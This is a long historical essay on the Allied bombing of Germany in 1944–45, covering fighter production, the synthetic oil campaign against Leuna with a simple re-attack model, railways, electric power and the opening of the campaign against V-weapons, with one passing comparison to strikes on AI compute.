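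Such claims tend to be too high, but even at face value they were lower than production. In January alone, German factories delivered 1,315 single-engine and 240 twin-engine fighters. By the Enemy Objectives Unit's arithmetic, the German fighter force might have been expected to grow, though perhaps not by much, since the claims may leave out accidents and losses in the east. But the worst shortage was of experienced pilots. A factory could replace a lost fighter with an identical one within weeks, whereas training a new pilot took months and used fuel that Germany would soon lack. German air generals said they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the landings on D-Day, 6 June.

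Bombing the aircraft factories attacked Germany's war potential, holding back the growth of the fighter force without shrinking it. The escort fighters attacked the force itself and decided the outcome. The bombing and the escorts depended on each other, since the Luftwaffe would have had little reason to fight escorts flying alone. Raids on the factories drew its fighters into combat, and would have done so even if every bomb had missed.

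Some bombs also hit finished aircraft parked at the plants. According to the aircraft report, hundreds were lost, and this was the main benefit of the early 1944 raids because those fighters would otherwise have reached squadrons before the invasion. Like combat losses, these losses took effect almost at once.

If a shortage of pilots limited the German air force, most of the aircraft that Germany failed to build would have stood idle. The report concedes that shortages of pilots or fuel might have grounded them, but concludes that the lost production probably shortened the war by some months. It offers no calculation to support this conclusion, and the evidence about pilots counts against it.

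### The missing aircraft of 1944

Fighter acceptances peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, but only a minority of the new fighters appeared in combat. Frydag said he had asked repeatedly why his industry should make such an effort when the number of aircraft in service stayed the same. The Survey studied what had happened to the rest of the fighters and found no clear answer. It suggested that they might have been lost on the way to their units, destroyed on airfields, or stranded without fuel or pilots. It also said the production figures might be inflated.

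A blog post, *allied bombing and german aircraft* (2015), favors the last explanation. It says the Survey could not account for 17,000 aircraft, including 8,000 fighters, and suggests that Speer and Saur rigged the figures to satisfy Hitler. They had a motive, and Saur exaggerated in his claim about aircraft types. They may also have had the opportunity, because the Air Ministry had too few inspectors for so many sites and let company inspectors do much of the checking.

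But aircraft that nobody can trace may still have existed, and shortages of pilots, fuel and spares would have kept many real ones out of the air. If all 17,000 were fictitious, total output would have been lower in 1944 than in 1943, but fighter output would still have risen. The post gives a reported total of 26,000 fighters for 1944, so removing the 8,000 fighters among them leaves 18,000, compared with roughly 12,000 in 1943.

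## Synthetic oil and repeated attack, 1944–1945

Germany had little crude oil, and its invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 cut off one of its main foreign suppliers. It made up much of the shortfall with fuel made from coal. The main method was hydrogenation, in which plants combined coal or coal tar with hydrogen under high pressure to produce petrol. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted 13 synthetic plants, plus three that began small-scale production in 1944, and described them as Germany's only source of aviation gasoline. Air University History Office's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* puts their share at 75 per cent. By either account, the air force could not have flown for long without these plants.

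Most of Germany's imported oil came from the fields and refineries around Ploesti in Romania. Ploesti and Hungary together supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943. Fuel was scarce throughout the war, and the army and air force planned their operations around the shortage.

### Ploesti

American bombers attacked the Ploesti refineries at low level in August 1943. The Survey describes a daring raid with heavy losses but only a limited effect. Deliveries to Germany kept rising until April 1944, when the bombers returned after eight months.

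General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, wanted to attack oil again, but the head of the Royal Air Force had refused to let him send the Italian-based Fifteenth Air Force to Ploesti. Davis's *Gen Carl Spaatz and D Day* describes how Spaatz got round the refusal. On 5 April 1944 the Fifteenth set out to bomb the town's main railway yard, and most of its bombs fell on a group of refineries. Two more raids on the yard that month had the same result. German imports of finished oil products fell from 186,000 tons in March to 104,000 in April.

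The defenders then learned to hide the refineries with smoke. They had about forty minutes' warning of a raid, enough to light hundreds of smoke pots and cover most of the area. *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, a chapter of the official air force history, describes an attempt on 10 June to get under the smoke with 36 dive-bombing fighters and 39 escorts. They partly damaged three refineries and lost 23 of the 75 aircraft. British aircraft had more success mining the Danube, which carried much of the oil. Soviet troops occupied the oilfield in August, ending the campaign against it.

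### The first raids on the synthetic plants

Spaatz also wanted to bomb the synthetic plants before the invasion of France. General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, chose a rival plan to bomb railways because he could measure its results, whereas Allied intelligence could not confirm that attacks on oil were working. In April he let Spaatz use two days of clear weather for oil targets, to test whether the Luftwaffe would fight to protect them.

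On 12 May about 800 bombers hit six synthetic oil plants. The Luftwaffe fought back, and the Americans lost 46 bombers and the Germans 65 fighters. A week later Speer told Hitler that "the enemy has struck us at one of our weakest points" and that if the attacks continued Germany would soon have no fuel production worth mentioning. The bombers returned on 28 and 29 May. On 8 June, two days after the landings in Normandy, Spaatz made oil the first target of both his air forces, and it stayed first until the strategic air war ended. By then American fighters controlled the daytime sky over Germany, so the bombers could attack the same plants repeatedly with bearable losses.

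Before the attacks, the synthetic plants made an average of 316,000 tons of fuel a month. The Survey found that output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, about 5 per cent of the earlier level. Their aviation gasoline output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. The April figure looks sound because a German fuel director questioned by CIOS, an Allied technical intelligence body, remembered about 180,000 tons.

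Germany's total fuel supply did not fall as far, because some refineries kept working, as did small plants that made benzol, a petrol substitute, from the by-products of coke ovens. The official history gives 927,000 tons from all sources in March, 715,000 in May and 472,000 in June. By September, according to *Autumn Assault On Germany*, a later chapter, the supply was about 23 per cent of its level before the campaign. The Air University History Office reports a fall of more than 90 per cent in all petroleum products by that month, but that figure fits the output of the synthetic plants, not the total supply.

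### Leuna

The largest synthetic oil plant was at Leuna, near Merseburg in central Germany. It covered 757 acres and employed about 33,000 people, 10,000 of them foreigners. According to CIOS, it produced 600,000 tons of liquid products a year at its peak, or roughly a sixth of the synthetic plants' combined output.

*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012) reproduces the log of attacks on Leuna kept by the Survey's Oil Division. The table combines that log with the dates in the Survey's summary report and shows output as a percentage of normal.

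| Attacks | Output just before | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | 96 | Restarted in about 10 days, reached 8 |
| 28 May | 8 | Restarted on 3 June, reached 76 |
| 7 July | 76 | Restarted in 2 days, reached 53 |
| 20 July | 53 | Restarted in 3 days, reached 35 |
| 28–29 July, then five more by 7 October | 35 | Shut until 14 October, then reached 20 |
| 2 and 8 November | 20 | Briefly halved, then reached 28 |
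| Six from 21 November to 12 December | 28 | Mostly shut, reached 15 by mid-January |
| 14 January 1945 | 15 | Shut for at least two weeks, reached 20 by April |
| 4–5 April | 20 | Shut for at least two weeks |

The Survey counted 22 attacks on Leuna, two of them British. Bombers flew 6,552 sorties and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity.

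The bombing destroyed little of the important machinery. The compressors and reactors were mostly behind thick walls, and the plant had many identical units side by side, so it could lose several and keep running. Production usually stopped because bombs cut the pipes, cables and sewers that connected the equipment. The attack of 12 May made more than 200 major breaks in the steam lines and power cables alone. Repair crews could mend this damage with ordinary materials, but it took an enormous amount of labour, and the Oil Division concluded that the bombing had used up man-hours more than it had destroyed equipment.

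Only about a tenth of the bombs dropped on Leuna fell inside the plant. It had smoke screens and 500 to 600 anti-aircraft guns, and in several of the early attacks a decoy plant nearby received more bombs than the real one. On 8 November bombers dropped 498 tons without hitting the plant, and output rose slightly over the following week. Crews did much of that autumn's bombing by radar through cloud, and the official historians reckon that 250 tons aimed by eye usually achieved more than 1,000 tons aimed by radar did.

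### Geilenberg's repair force

Speer put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of rebuilding the oil industry and gave him priority for labour and materials. Up to 350,000 people worked under him on repairs, smaller hidden plants and underground construction. The official history describes most of them as foreign slaves. They rebuilt the plants much faster than Allied commanders had thought possible, knowing that success would bring the bombers back. The raids killed 301 workers at Leuna.

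Geilenberg also tried to disperse the industry, as Saur had done with aircraft. This was harder with oil, because a hydrogenation plant was a single huge chemical system that depended on its own gas, steam and water, whereas a fighter factory could move its jigs into a textile mill. His new small plants gave Allied intelligence considerable trouble, but the dispersal and underground programmes were still unfinished when the war ended, so his only real option was to keep repairing the old plants where they stood.

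### The arithmetic of re-attack

A simple model shows what repair on this scale demands of an attacker. It is only an illustration. Suppose that every attack cuts output to zero, that repairs then bring it back to normal in a straight line over R days, and that an attack comes every T days. If T is no longer than R, output has climbed to T / R of normal when the next attack comes, and mean output is half of that:

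T / (2R)

If T is longer than R, the plant averages half its output for R days and then runs at full output until the next attack. Mean output is

1 − R / (2T)

Leuna's 22 attacks came about 15 days apart on average. A mean output of 9 per cent therefore implies a recovery time, R, of 15 / (2 × 0.09), or about 83 days. With the same recovery time, Leuna's output would have averaged 35 per cent if the attacks had come 58 days apart, like the two Schweinfurt raids of 1943, and 69 per cent if they had come 133 days apart, the gap that followed the second Schweinfurt raid.

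Other recovery times give these results:

| Recovery time | Mean output if attacked every 15 days | Interval needed to hold output to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 5 days |
| 83 days | 9% | 15 days |
| 180 days | 4% | 32 days |
| 365 days | 2% | 66 days |

If an attacker already strikes every two weeks, a longer recovery time reduces output only slightly further, because the plant is mostly shut anyway. But the attacker can hold output down with fewer attacks. Holding a plant to 9 per cent of normal output for a year takes nearly 70 attacks if it needs a month to recover, about 24 if it needs 83 days, and only five or six if it needs a year.

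The 83 days are close to an estimate in the Leuna log, which put full recovery at 84 days after the raid of 28 May. The agreement is partly luck, because the attacks were unevenly spaced, several did not stop production, and the same estimate put the plant at 70 per cent after only 22 days. Recovery also slowed as the damage built up. In June and July, output rose at rates that would have brought the plant back to normal in three to eight weeks. After the heavy attacks of 28 and 29 July, the log's estimate was 150 days to reach 80 per cent of capacity, and after the January attack it was 270 days to reach 70 per cent.

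So repeat attacks were most needed at the start, when repairs were quickest. The bombers were supporting the invasion in June and did not attack Leuna for 40 days, which let its output recover from zero to three-quarters of normal. The official historians thought that even in September, when hardly any German oil plant was working, a few weeks without bombing might have let production recover to 60 per cent.

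### From the plants to the front

Germany had fuel in reserve when the attacks began. According to *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*, an article on the squadron history site 429sqn.ca, stocks of aviation fuel were higher in May 1944 than at any earlier point in the war, after a year of saving fuel and expanding production. Consumption exceeded production from May onwards, and the Survey found that oil stocks were practically gone in six months.

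The M / f formula used for ball bearings gives a rough estimate of those stocks. Germany's total supply was down by about a quarter in May, by half in June and by more than three-quarters in September, so f, the fraction of supply lost, averaged perhaps 0.6 over the six months. That implies a stock of about three and a half months' supply. The actual stock was probably smaller, because the forces were also cutting their consumption. TracesOfWar's *Will The Nazi War Machine Run Dry and Crash*, a wartime article, put the June stocks at two months' minimum needs for the army and three for the air force.

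Oil's cushion of three and a half months was close to what Allied planners had expected to find in ball bearings, so it was not unusually thin by the standards of 1943. The bombers used it up by keeping oil production low for half a year, which they never managed with bearings.

The first effects came well before the stocks ran out, because commanders could see the shortage coming and chose to cut training. *Twenty Missions in Hell*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that by 6 June, less than four weeks after the first raid on the synthetic plants, the Allies had intercepted a message saying that Germany no longer had enough fuel for training. In August the Germans cut the final running-in of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. The Luftwaffe was already short of experienced pilots and could not properly train their replacements. But its existing pilots could still fly,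 so a cut in training in June would have weakened the squadrons mainly in the autumn and winter.

The army felt the shortage more gradually. Lack of fuel slowed armoured divisions through the summer, though combat losses and damaged railways did too. By December, Speer considered the shortage catastrophic.

On 16 December 1944, seven months after the first raid on Leuna, Germany launched a major offensive through the Ardennes in Belgium and Luxembourg, although it did not have enough fuel to sustain the operation. It counted on capturing Allied stocks. When that failed, Germany lost many armoured units because their tanks had run out of fuel. The offensive still delayed Allied plans by at least six weeks, according to the official history.

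The Survey's most dramatic example is from the eastern front. According to the Survey, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet bridgehead at Baranov in early 1945, but the tanks could not move for lack of petrol and Soviet forces overran them. The Survey could not visit Soviet-held territory, so the number may be unreliable.

Oil bombing took about a month to affect the training schools and six or seven months to cripple large ground operations. It badly limited what Germany could do with its armies, but for most of that time Germany could still save enough fuel for one offensive.

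### Explosives and rubber

The bombers did more damage to the chemical industry than they had planned. Synthetic oil and ammonia both take large amounts of hydrogen to make, so German firms had often built the plants for them together. Leuna alone produced about a third of the country's synthetic nitrogen, which goes into fertiliser and explosives. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year.

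Agriculture received 54 per cent of the nitrogen in the 1943–44 crop year, which left about 35,000 tons a month for munitions and all other uses. The government first planned to cut agriculture's share to 25 per cent and then eliminated it, which protected explosives production for some months. But by December total nitrogen output was well below 35,000 tons a month, and farms had no share left to divert. The loss of methanol, another ingredient of high explosives, worsened the shortage. Munitions makers began to fill shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt. Anti-aircraft crews received orders to fire only when aircraft were attacking the site they guarded and the crews were sure of a hit.

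A few weeks before the end of the war, some nitrogen went back to agriculture. Speer said he had decided on his own that the war was lost and that the next year's crop mattered more.

Synthetic rubber shows the difference between attacking a factory once and cutting off what it needs. In June 1943 the Eighth Air Force bombed the large rubber plant at Hüls. The plant closed for a month, was back to 72 per cent after three months and recovered fully after seven, because nobody attacked it again. In the summer of 1944 it lost much of its output because bombers had knocked out the Ruhr oil plants that supplied its gas. The largest rubber plant, at Schkopau, stopped because it lost its supply of hydrogen from Leuna. By the end of 1944 German production of synthetic rubber had fallen to a sixth of its wartime peak.

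This is about as close as the air war in Europe came to the industrial web that American theory described. The effect was also slow, and the Survey found no sign that the rubber shortage had limited the German army before the war ended.

### What the attackers knew

The Allies' estimates of German fighter production were wrong by more than half, but their estimates of oil production were good. In the summer of 1944 Allied analysts calculated that Germany had lost about half its oil output, and captured records later showed that they were very nearly right.

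Intercepted messages were a large part of the reason. Davis explains that the synthetic plants sent Berlin reports of bomb damage using the Enigma cipher machine, and the Allies could read them. The intercepts also showed how seriously the Germans took the attacks. The day after the first raid, the Luftwaffe ordered anti-aircraft guns moved from fighter factories and the eastern front to the oil plants. A week later, Hitler's headquarters ordered more vehicles converted to wood gas, a very inefficient fuel. Air Chief Marshal Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, had favoured bombing railways, but he accepted that oil was worth attacking when he heard of the intercepts.

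Eisenhower did not have this evidence in March. It became available only after the trial raids had begun, so the attack had to start before anyone could prove its value.

The Allies knew less about the plants as the campaign went on. Weather, smoke and camouflage hid them, reconnaissance aircraft often failed to return, and Geilenberg's new sites were hard to find. By mid-October commanders had stopped waiting for photographs and made it policy to re-attack without them. That was sensible if letting a plant restart unnoticed was worse than bombing one that was already shut, but it used a lot of bombs. The three Allied bomber forces dropped 12,592 tons on oil targets in October and 37,096 in November. By Allied estimates, nearly tripling the tonnage only held German production steady, at 30 per cent of the old level in October and 31 per cent in November.

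### Why oil succeeded where bearings failed

The simplest explanation is that the Allies dropped far more bombs on oil than on bearings. Leuna alone received 50% more bombs than the whole German bearing industry did during the war, and the November tonnage on oil was three times the bearing total. The Allies could not have dropped that much in 1943, and no target system was fairly tested with the force they had then. If they had returned to Schweinfurt every two weeks with the bombers of late 1944, the bearing campaign might have looked much more successful.

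But dropping more bombs on the bearing plants would not have removed all of the differences between bearings and fuel. Germany could buy bearings from Sweden and Switzerland and redesign machines to need fewer of them. It had no comparable way to replace hundreds of thousands of tons of fuel a month, and wood gas could not power fighter aircraft. Bearing makers could also move their machines out of Schweinfurt within months, which Geilenberg could not do with a hydrogenation plant. A finished tank already had its bearings but needed more fuel within days, so a fuel shortage stopped weapons Germany already had, while a bearing shortage could only reduce the number of new ones.

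The oil campaign also had help that the attacks on ball bearings did not. The Soviet army took Ploesti just as the synthetic plants were failing, and fighting on two fronts burned fuel far faster than in a quiet year. With the same stocks and the same bombed plants, a Germany at peace would have had much longer to make repairs before it ran out of petrol.

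## Railways and electric power in Germany

Bombing the synthetic oil plants took fuel from Germany's tanks and aircraft, but its factories ran mainly on coal. Trains and barges carried the coal, and power stations burned much of it to make electricity. Every industry uses transport and electric power, so they are a different kind of target from a factory that makes one product.

A tank maker could keep three months' supply of bearings in a warehouse, but a service such as rail transport cannot be stored, so its failure affects all of its users at once. Many of those users matter little to the war. When a railway loses a tenth of its capacity, the government can cancel holiday trains and furniture deliveries, and arms production may be unaffected. An attacker has to destroy more capacity than this unimportant traffic uses before weapons production suffers.

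The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the Germans worried far more about attacks on basic industries and services than about attacks on arms factories or cities.

### How the railways failed

Germany's railways carried about three-quarters of its freight, measured by weight and distance, while rivers and canals carried about a fifth and roads less than 3 per cent. *NATO Inland Transport as a Potential Rear-Area Target System* (Dews, 1980), a study for the research organisation RAND based on the Survey's detailed reports, describes a rail network with many alternative routes and spare track. The network had 987,000 freight cars in June 1944, up from 593,000 in June 1937, partly because Germany had seized cars from occupied countries. The transport minister thought the system "crisis proof", although a car now took ten days on average to make a delivery and be ready for the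 next load, compared with 4.7 days in 1937. This was partly because the average journey had become about 50 per cent longer.

Before September 1944, Allied bombers hit German railways only sporadically, and the Survey found no serious effect. Much heavier raids followed in September and October, and traffic fell:

| Week | Freight cars loaded |
|---|---|
| Ending 19 August 1944 | about 900,000 |
| Last week of October | 700,000 |
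| Ending 23 December | 550,000 |
| Ending 3 March 1945 | 214,000 |

After that, the railway was too disorganised to keep useful statistics. Germany was also losing territory during these months, so bombing does not account for the whole fall.

The heavy bombers aimed mainly at marshalling yards, where railway workers sort freight cars into trains. The yards were large enough to hit from high altitude in poor weather. But as Dews explains, a raid on a yard seldom stopped through traffic, because at least one line usually survived and workers could often repair the most important damage within a day. Army units travelled in complete trains, which needed no sorting and had priority over all other traffic. Mixed trains, with a few cars for each of many customers, did need sorting, and according to one German official they made up 93 per cent of the trains delayed. By the spring of 1945, the yards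 could sort only about 40 per cent of the cars they had been built to handle.

The first shortages were therefore of components and half-finished products, which the dispersed aircraft factories had to send one another.

The canals failed faster than the railways. On 23 September 1944 bombers broke the banks of the Dortmund-Ems Canal, which linked the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to the north. The canal drained, and traffic stopped for four weeks. Further raids every three or four weeks on this canal and the neighbouring Mittelland Canal kept both shut almost continuously. The bombers could wait until repairs were nearly finished because a half-repaired canal carries no traffic, whereas the oil plant at Leuna had needed an attack about every two weeks because it could make some fuel when only half repaired.

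On 14 October a bomb happened to set off demolition charges that the Germans had placed on the suspension bridge at Cologne, and the bridge fell and blocked the Rhine. The wreckage was still there when American troops arrived five months later, although some boats had got past at high water. The Survey concluded that a small tonnage of bombs on a few well-chosen targets could have closed the main waterways much earlier in the war.

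### Coal

Coal made up about 40 per cent of German rail traffic. At the beginning of 1944, the railway division that served most of the Ruhr supplied 21,400 cars a day for loading coal. After the September raids, the Survey found, it supplied 12,000, and most of that coal stayed inside the Ruhr. In January 1945 the division supplied 9,000, and in February the Allies cut the Ruhr off almost completely.

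The coal shortage then made itself worse, because the locomotives that hauled coal also burned it. The railway began to confiscate the coal it was carrying, yet its stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March some railway divisions in southern Germany had less than a day's supply, and locomotives stood idle.

Steel output in the Ruhr fell by 80 per cent between June and December 1944. The raids damaged some furnaces and rolling mills, but the loss of electricity, gas, water and transport did more harm. Even so, the Survey did not think the steel shortage was decisive, and some German industries still had ample stocks of steel at the end of the war.

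Overall production held up well through November, then fell in nearly every industry from December. Production of tanks and other armoured vehicles hit its wartime peak of 1,854 in December, three months after the heavy raids on transport began. A tank finished that month would have contained steel and parts moved by rail weeks or months earlier.

The Survey called the attack on transport "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". This judgment was well founded, because the attack reduced every kind of war production, while even the oil campaign had left most factories running. On 15 March 1945 Speer told Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks. But the Survey acknowledged that Allied troops overran the front before the full effects reached it. It believed the German armies would have had to stop fighting effectively within a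 few months anyway, which is plausible but untested.

The army kept its trains running much longer than industry did. It assembled its forces for the Ardennes offensive by rail in December, but arrivals were so uncertain that couriers travelled with tank shipments and reported where they got stuck. Dews credits the rail attacks with delaying the offensive and leaving it poorly supplied.

### Oil or transport

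Solly Zuckerman, the British scientist who drew up the plan to bomb railways before the invasion of France, defended it in 1990 in The New York Review of Books. He had studied the results of Allied bombing in Italy, where attacks on six rail centres between Naples and Palermo had almost paralysed the network before the landings in Sicily. He proposed doing the same in northern France and Belgium, and then in Germany.

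His opponents argued that Europe's railways had too much spare capacity. The Enemy Objectives Unit, which favoured oil, wrote that the economy could usually absorb damage to railways "without producing effects on the fighting capabilities of the enemy". Germany also had far more marshalling yards than Italy, including 23 large ones in the Essen railway division alone, so neighbouring yards could take over the work of a damaged one.

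The air commanders met on 23 March 1944 to choose between railways and oil as targets. Tedder argued that Germany had enough fuel in stock that attacking oil would have no immediate effect on the invasion, and he called the railways "the one common denominator of the whole enemy war effort". The commanders chose railways for the invasion and left oil for the longer term. According to Zuckerman, French railway records showed that traffic in the northern half of the country had almost stopped by the landings in June. Those who had expected spare capacity to absorb the damage were wrong about France, at least under an attack this heavy.

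In September, however, a new Anglo-American targets committee put oil first in the bombing of Germany and ranked transport lower. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that by January 1945 the committee's members knew they had a reputation as "oil fanatics". Bombers often attacked the railways only when the weather was too bad for the targets the committee preferred.

The historian Alfred Mierzejewski reopened the question using German records that the Survey had not fully used. In *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, Mierzejewski (2007) argues that German industry depended to an extraordinary degree on timely deliveries, above all of coal. Zuckerman reports him as finding that even unsystematic bombing of rail centres had begun to destroy the economy by October 1944, and that four months after the September attacks the exchange of coal and other vital goods had broken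 down. Oil, by contrast, was "not crucial to German industry". Zuckerman went further and claimed that a concentrated attack on railways might have ended the war several months earlier.

Zuckerman was defending his own plan, and his claim about an earlier end to the war is speculation. He pointed out that bombing oil had not prevented the Ardennes offensive, but neither had bombing railways. Mierzejewski is convincing about the factories, but the oil planners mainly wanted to ground aircraft and stop tanks. The fuel shortage began to affect pilot training within a month, much sooner than the transport attack affected production. An attacker trying to shut down an economy should have preferred railways, while one trying to weaken forces already in the field had better reasons to choose oil.

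The oil and rail campaigns also competed less than has been argued. Oil plants relied on railways to bring in coal and carry their products to the front. On cloudy days, a marshalling yard was often the only worthwhile target bombers could hit.

Mierzejewski thought damage to the yards was the main cause of the breakdown. The Survey's transport specialists preferred attacks on the lines, especially at bridges, and Dews concludes that the campaign succeeded "due more to brute force than skill". This disagreement is partly about the purpose of the attacks. Cutting a line stops every train that uses it, including the army's, while wrecking a yard mainly stops the mixed freight on which industry depended.

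### The power stations nobody targeted

The Allies debated an attack on German electricity at length but never carried one out, apart from isolated raids. They held back partly because they believed the national grid could replace power lost in one area with power from another. The Survey found that this belief was wrong. The supply had been precarious since the beginning of the war and kept getting worse. Secret minutes recorded German officials' fear that the Allies would discover how vulnerable it was.

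The Survey estimated what Germany would have lost if bombers had destroyed its larger generating plants:

| Plants destroyed | Share of generating capacity lost |
|---|---|
| 5 large plants | 8% |
| 45 plants of 100,000 kilowatts or more | almost 40% |
| 95 plants of 50,000 kilowatts or more | over 50% |

The Survey judged that any considerable loss of electric power would have directly affected essential war production. Germany had no stocks of electricity to draw on, and its power plants were relatively easy to damage and slow to repair. The Survey believed the Allies would have seriously harmed German war production if they had attacked power plants and substations as soon as their bombers could reach them.

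The plan looks weaker when compared with bombing oil. Nearly all Axis oil came from 54 sites, whereas 45 power plants provided less than half of Germany's electricity. The case for bombing power plants therefore depends on how much electricity Germany could spare. The government could have cut off households and civilian industry first, just as it took nitrogen from farms to make explosives. The fears recorded in the secret minutes don't settle the question, since Speer had also predicted ruin from the loss of ball bearings.

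It is also unclear how many raids the plan would have needed. The Survey's summary describes repairs as difficult and time-consuming but gives no recovery time. Under the simple model used for Leuna, holding 45 plants to 9 per cent of normal output would take about 1,100 attacks a year if each plant needed 83 days to recover, or about 250 if each needed a year. The Allies might have managed the lower rate in late 1944, but the higher one would have required a very large share of their bombers.

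McMorrow (2018), in *Air Power's Missed Opportunity*, a student paper at the US Naval War College, notes that coal generated about 80 per cent of Germany's wartime electricity and that trains carried about 90 per cent of the coal. Attacking the railways therefore also reduced the power supply. Speer's ministry, in an intercepted message of 20 October 1944 quoted by Zuckerman, blamed damaged transport and lack of power for stopping 30 to 50 per cent of all works in western Germany. This suggests that power cuts did reduce production, but it does not show how much bombing the power stations directly would have achieved.

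Later wars offer little support for attacking electricity. Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force major who reviewed attacks on national power systems, concluded that they were justified only to reduce war production in a war of attrition against a country that supplied itself without outside help. He thought the military benefit was otherwise minimal and the harm to civilians politically damaging. Germany in 1944 nearly met his condition, so the Survey may be right about Germany even if its advice would have failed elsewhere.

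### What intelligence missed

The American air plan of 1941 ranked transport second and electric power third among German targets. By March 1943 neither was among the top seven on the Committee of Operations Analysts' list. McMorrow argues that transport was falling down the list just as Germany came to depend on it more. That dependence had grown because Germany had dispersed its aircraft plants and because its efforts to make better use of factory space had left many plants with smaller stocks of parts.

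Even so, transport might have been the wrong target in 1943. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany that year, compared with 481,400 in the second half of 1944. A force that could not keep the ball-bearing plants shut was unlikely to paralyse a national railway. By September 1944 the Allies had the bombers and the evidence from France, so transport's low priority was harder to justify.

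The planners had overestimated the damage from losing ball bearings and underestimated the damage from losing transport. They first thought the railways had no spare capacity, but later judged that almost a third of rail traffic could be lost without harming the war effort. They were right that there was spare capacity, but they could not tell from this estimate that the sorting of cars would break down while there were still plenty of cars and locomotives, or that a shortage of coal would in turn stop the trains.

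American planners had a similar gap in their knowledge of electricity. New York financiers who had funded German projects before the war gave them detailed information about the grid. According to McMorrow, this helped the planners understand how Germany distributed power but not where the power stations got their coal.

Photographs of marshalling yards showed craters and wrecked cars but not how much freight was getting through. Intercepted messages could have supplied some of that information, but Zuckerman says that the main intelligence agencies rarely read the ones about railways. In the autumn of 1944, commanders mostly judged the campaign by whether enough German military traffic was still moving, but that traffic had priority and so was the last to suffer. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes air commanders as sharing the general disillusionment that winter, when Germany's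 war effort was about to collapse.

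## V-weapons and the attempt to stop retaliation at its source

Germany's railways were failing in the winter of 1944–45, but its forces were still firing missiles at London and Antwerp. The Allied campaign against these weapons was the war's closest test of whether bombing can stop an enemy from retaliating, which is also a central question about strikes on AI compute.

Germany used two main types of missile. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft, an ancestor of the cruise missile, and the V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. Gruen (1998), in *Preemptive Defense*, a US Air Force history of the Allied response, describes them:

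| | V-1 | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 360 mph | 3,355 mph |
| Range | 150 miles | 150 miles |
| Explosive | 1,870 lb | 1,650 lb |
| Fuel | Low-grade fuel oil | Alcohol and liquid oxygen |
| Launched from | Catapult ramp or aircraft | Fixed or mobile platform |
| Warning | Up to ten seconds | None |

Guns, fighters and balloons could bring down a V-1, but nothing could stop a V-2 in flight. Neither weapon was accurate enough to hit a target much smaller than a large city.

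The letter V first stood for *Versuchsmuster*, or experimental model. According to *CROSSBOW*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, German propagandists later made it stand for *Vergeltungswaffe*, a weapon of vengeance or reprisal, and presented the missiles as an answer to the bombing of German cities. But the army had begun working on rockets in about 1930, long before that bombing, partly because the Versailles treaty barred Germany from building military aircraft. The Luftwaffe began the V-1 in 1942 because it did not want the army to get all the credit for saving Germany.

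Both services planned to open fire on 15 January 1944. They hoped to fire 94,000 tons of explosive at England in a month, with the help of long-range guns that never came into use. That would have taken about 100,000 missiles, so the plan was never realistic. A smaller attack might still disrupt the invasion of France, frighten civilians and draw Allied bombers away from German industry.

### Peenemünde

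The army and the Luftwaffe developed the missiles at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast. British intelligence heard of long-range weapons from agents and prisoners in late 1942. Photographs taken the following spring and summer showed first a V-1 on its ramp and then several rockets. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the rockets were a hoax. British experts had assumed solid fuel and estimated a weight of 60 to 100 tons, while the V-2 actually weighed about 12. Cherwell rightly called a rocket of the estimated size nonsense, but he did not consider that the Germans might be using liquid fuel.

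Even Cherwell agreed that the RAF should bomb the station. On the night of 17 August 1943, hours after the first American raid on Schweinfurt, 571 British bombers dropped nearly 2,000 tons of bombs in the area. The RAF lost 40 bombers and 290 men. The raid killed more than 700 people, including one of Germany's most valuable rocket experts and many foreign labourers, but it seems to have missed the test stands and wind tunnels. The Germans then moved production elsewhere, as they had probably already planned to do.

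### The launch sites

The Allies code-named their whole campaign against the missiles Crossbow, and much of it targeted northern France. The most conspicuous targets there were seven enormous concrete structures known as the large sites. American bombers attacked the first, at Watten, ten days after the Peenemünde raid, and British intelligence estimated that repairs would take up to three months.

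The Allies generally assumed that the large sites would fire rockets. Inspectors who examined the sites in 1945 concluded that only one, at Wizernes, had been designed to assemble and launch V-2s. German officers had realized that concrete bunkers would attract bombers, so they had insisted on mobile launchers, which needed only a few sheds and were much harder to find.

In October 1943 reconnaissance aircraft began to find V-1 ramps, many of them pointing at London. The Allies called the launch sites "ski sites" because each had long, curved buildings that looked like skis from the air. The Germans planned 150, began 96 and finished 22. On 24 December the Eighth Air Force, in its largest operation up to then, dropped 1,700 tons of bombs on 23 of the sites. Thirteen of its 29 missions in January and February 1944 were against V-weapon targets. By June the ski sites were in ruins.

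The Germans had already begun to replace them. Their new "modified sites" had wooden ramps, fewer buildings and excellent camouflage. The Allies knew about these sites by the end of April, but few commanders were worried. On 11 June the Air Ministry received a report of a trainload of V-1s passing through Belgium and filed it without acting. The first V-1s crossed the Channel on the night of 12 June, six days after the invasion. On 15 and 16 June the Germans fired about 300 in little more than a day, and 73 hit London.

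### The bombing of the summer of 1944

Eisenhower immediately gave Crossbow targets priority over everything except the urgent needs of the battle in France. Heavy and medium bombers dropped 23,431 tons of bombs on them in the second half of June and 61,681 tons in July and August, according to *CROSSBOW-Second Phase* in The Army Air Forces in World War II. Crossbow targets received 42 per cent of the RAF's heavy-bomber tonnage in July, and 28 per cent of the combined tonnage of RAF Bomber Command and the Eighth Air Force over July and August.

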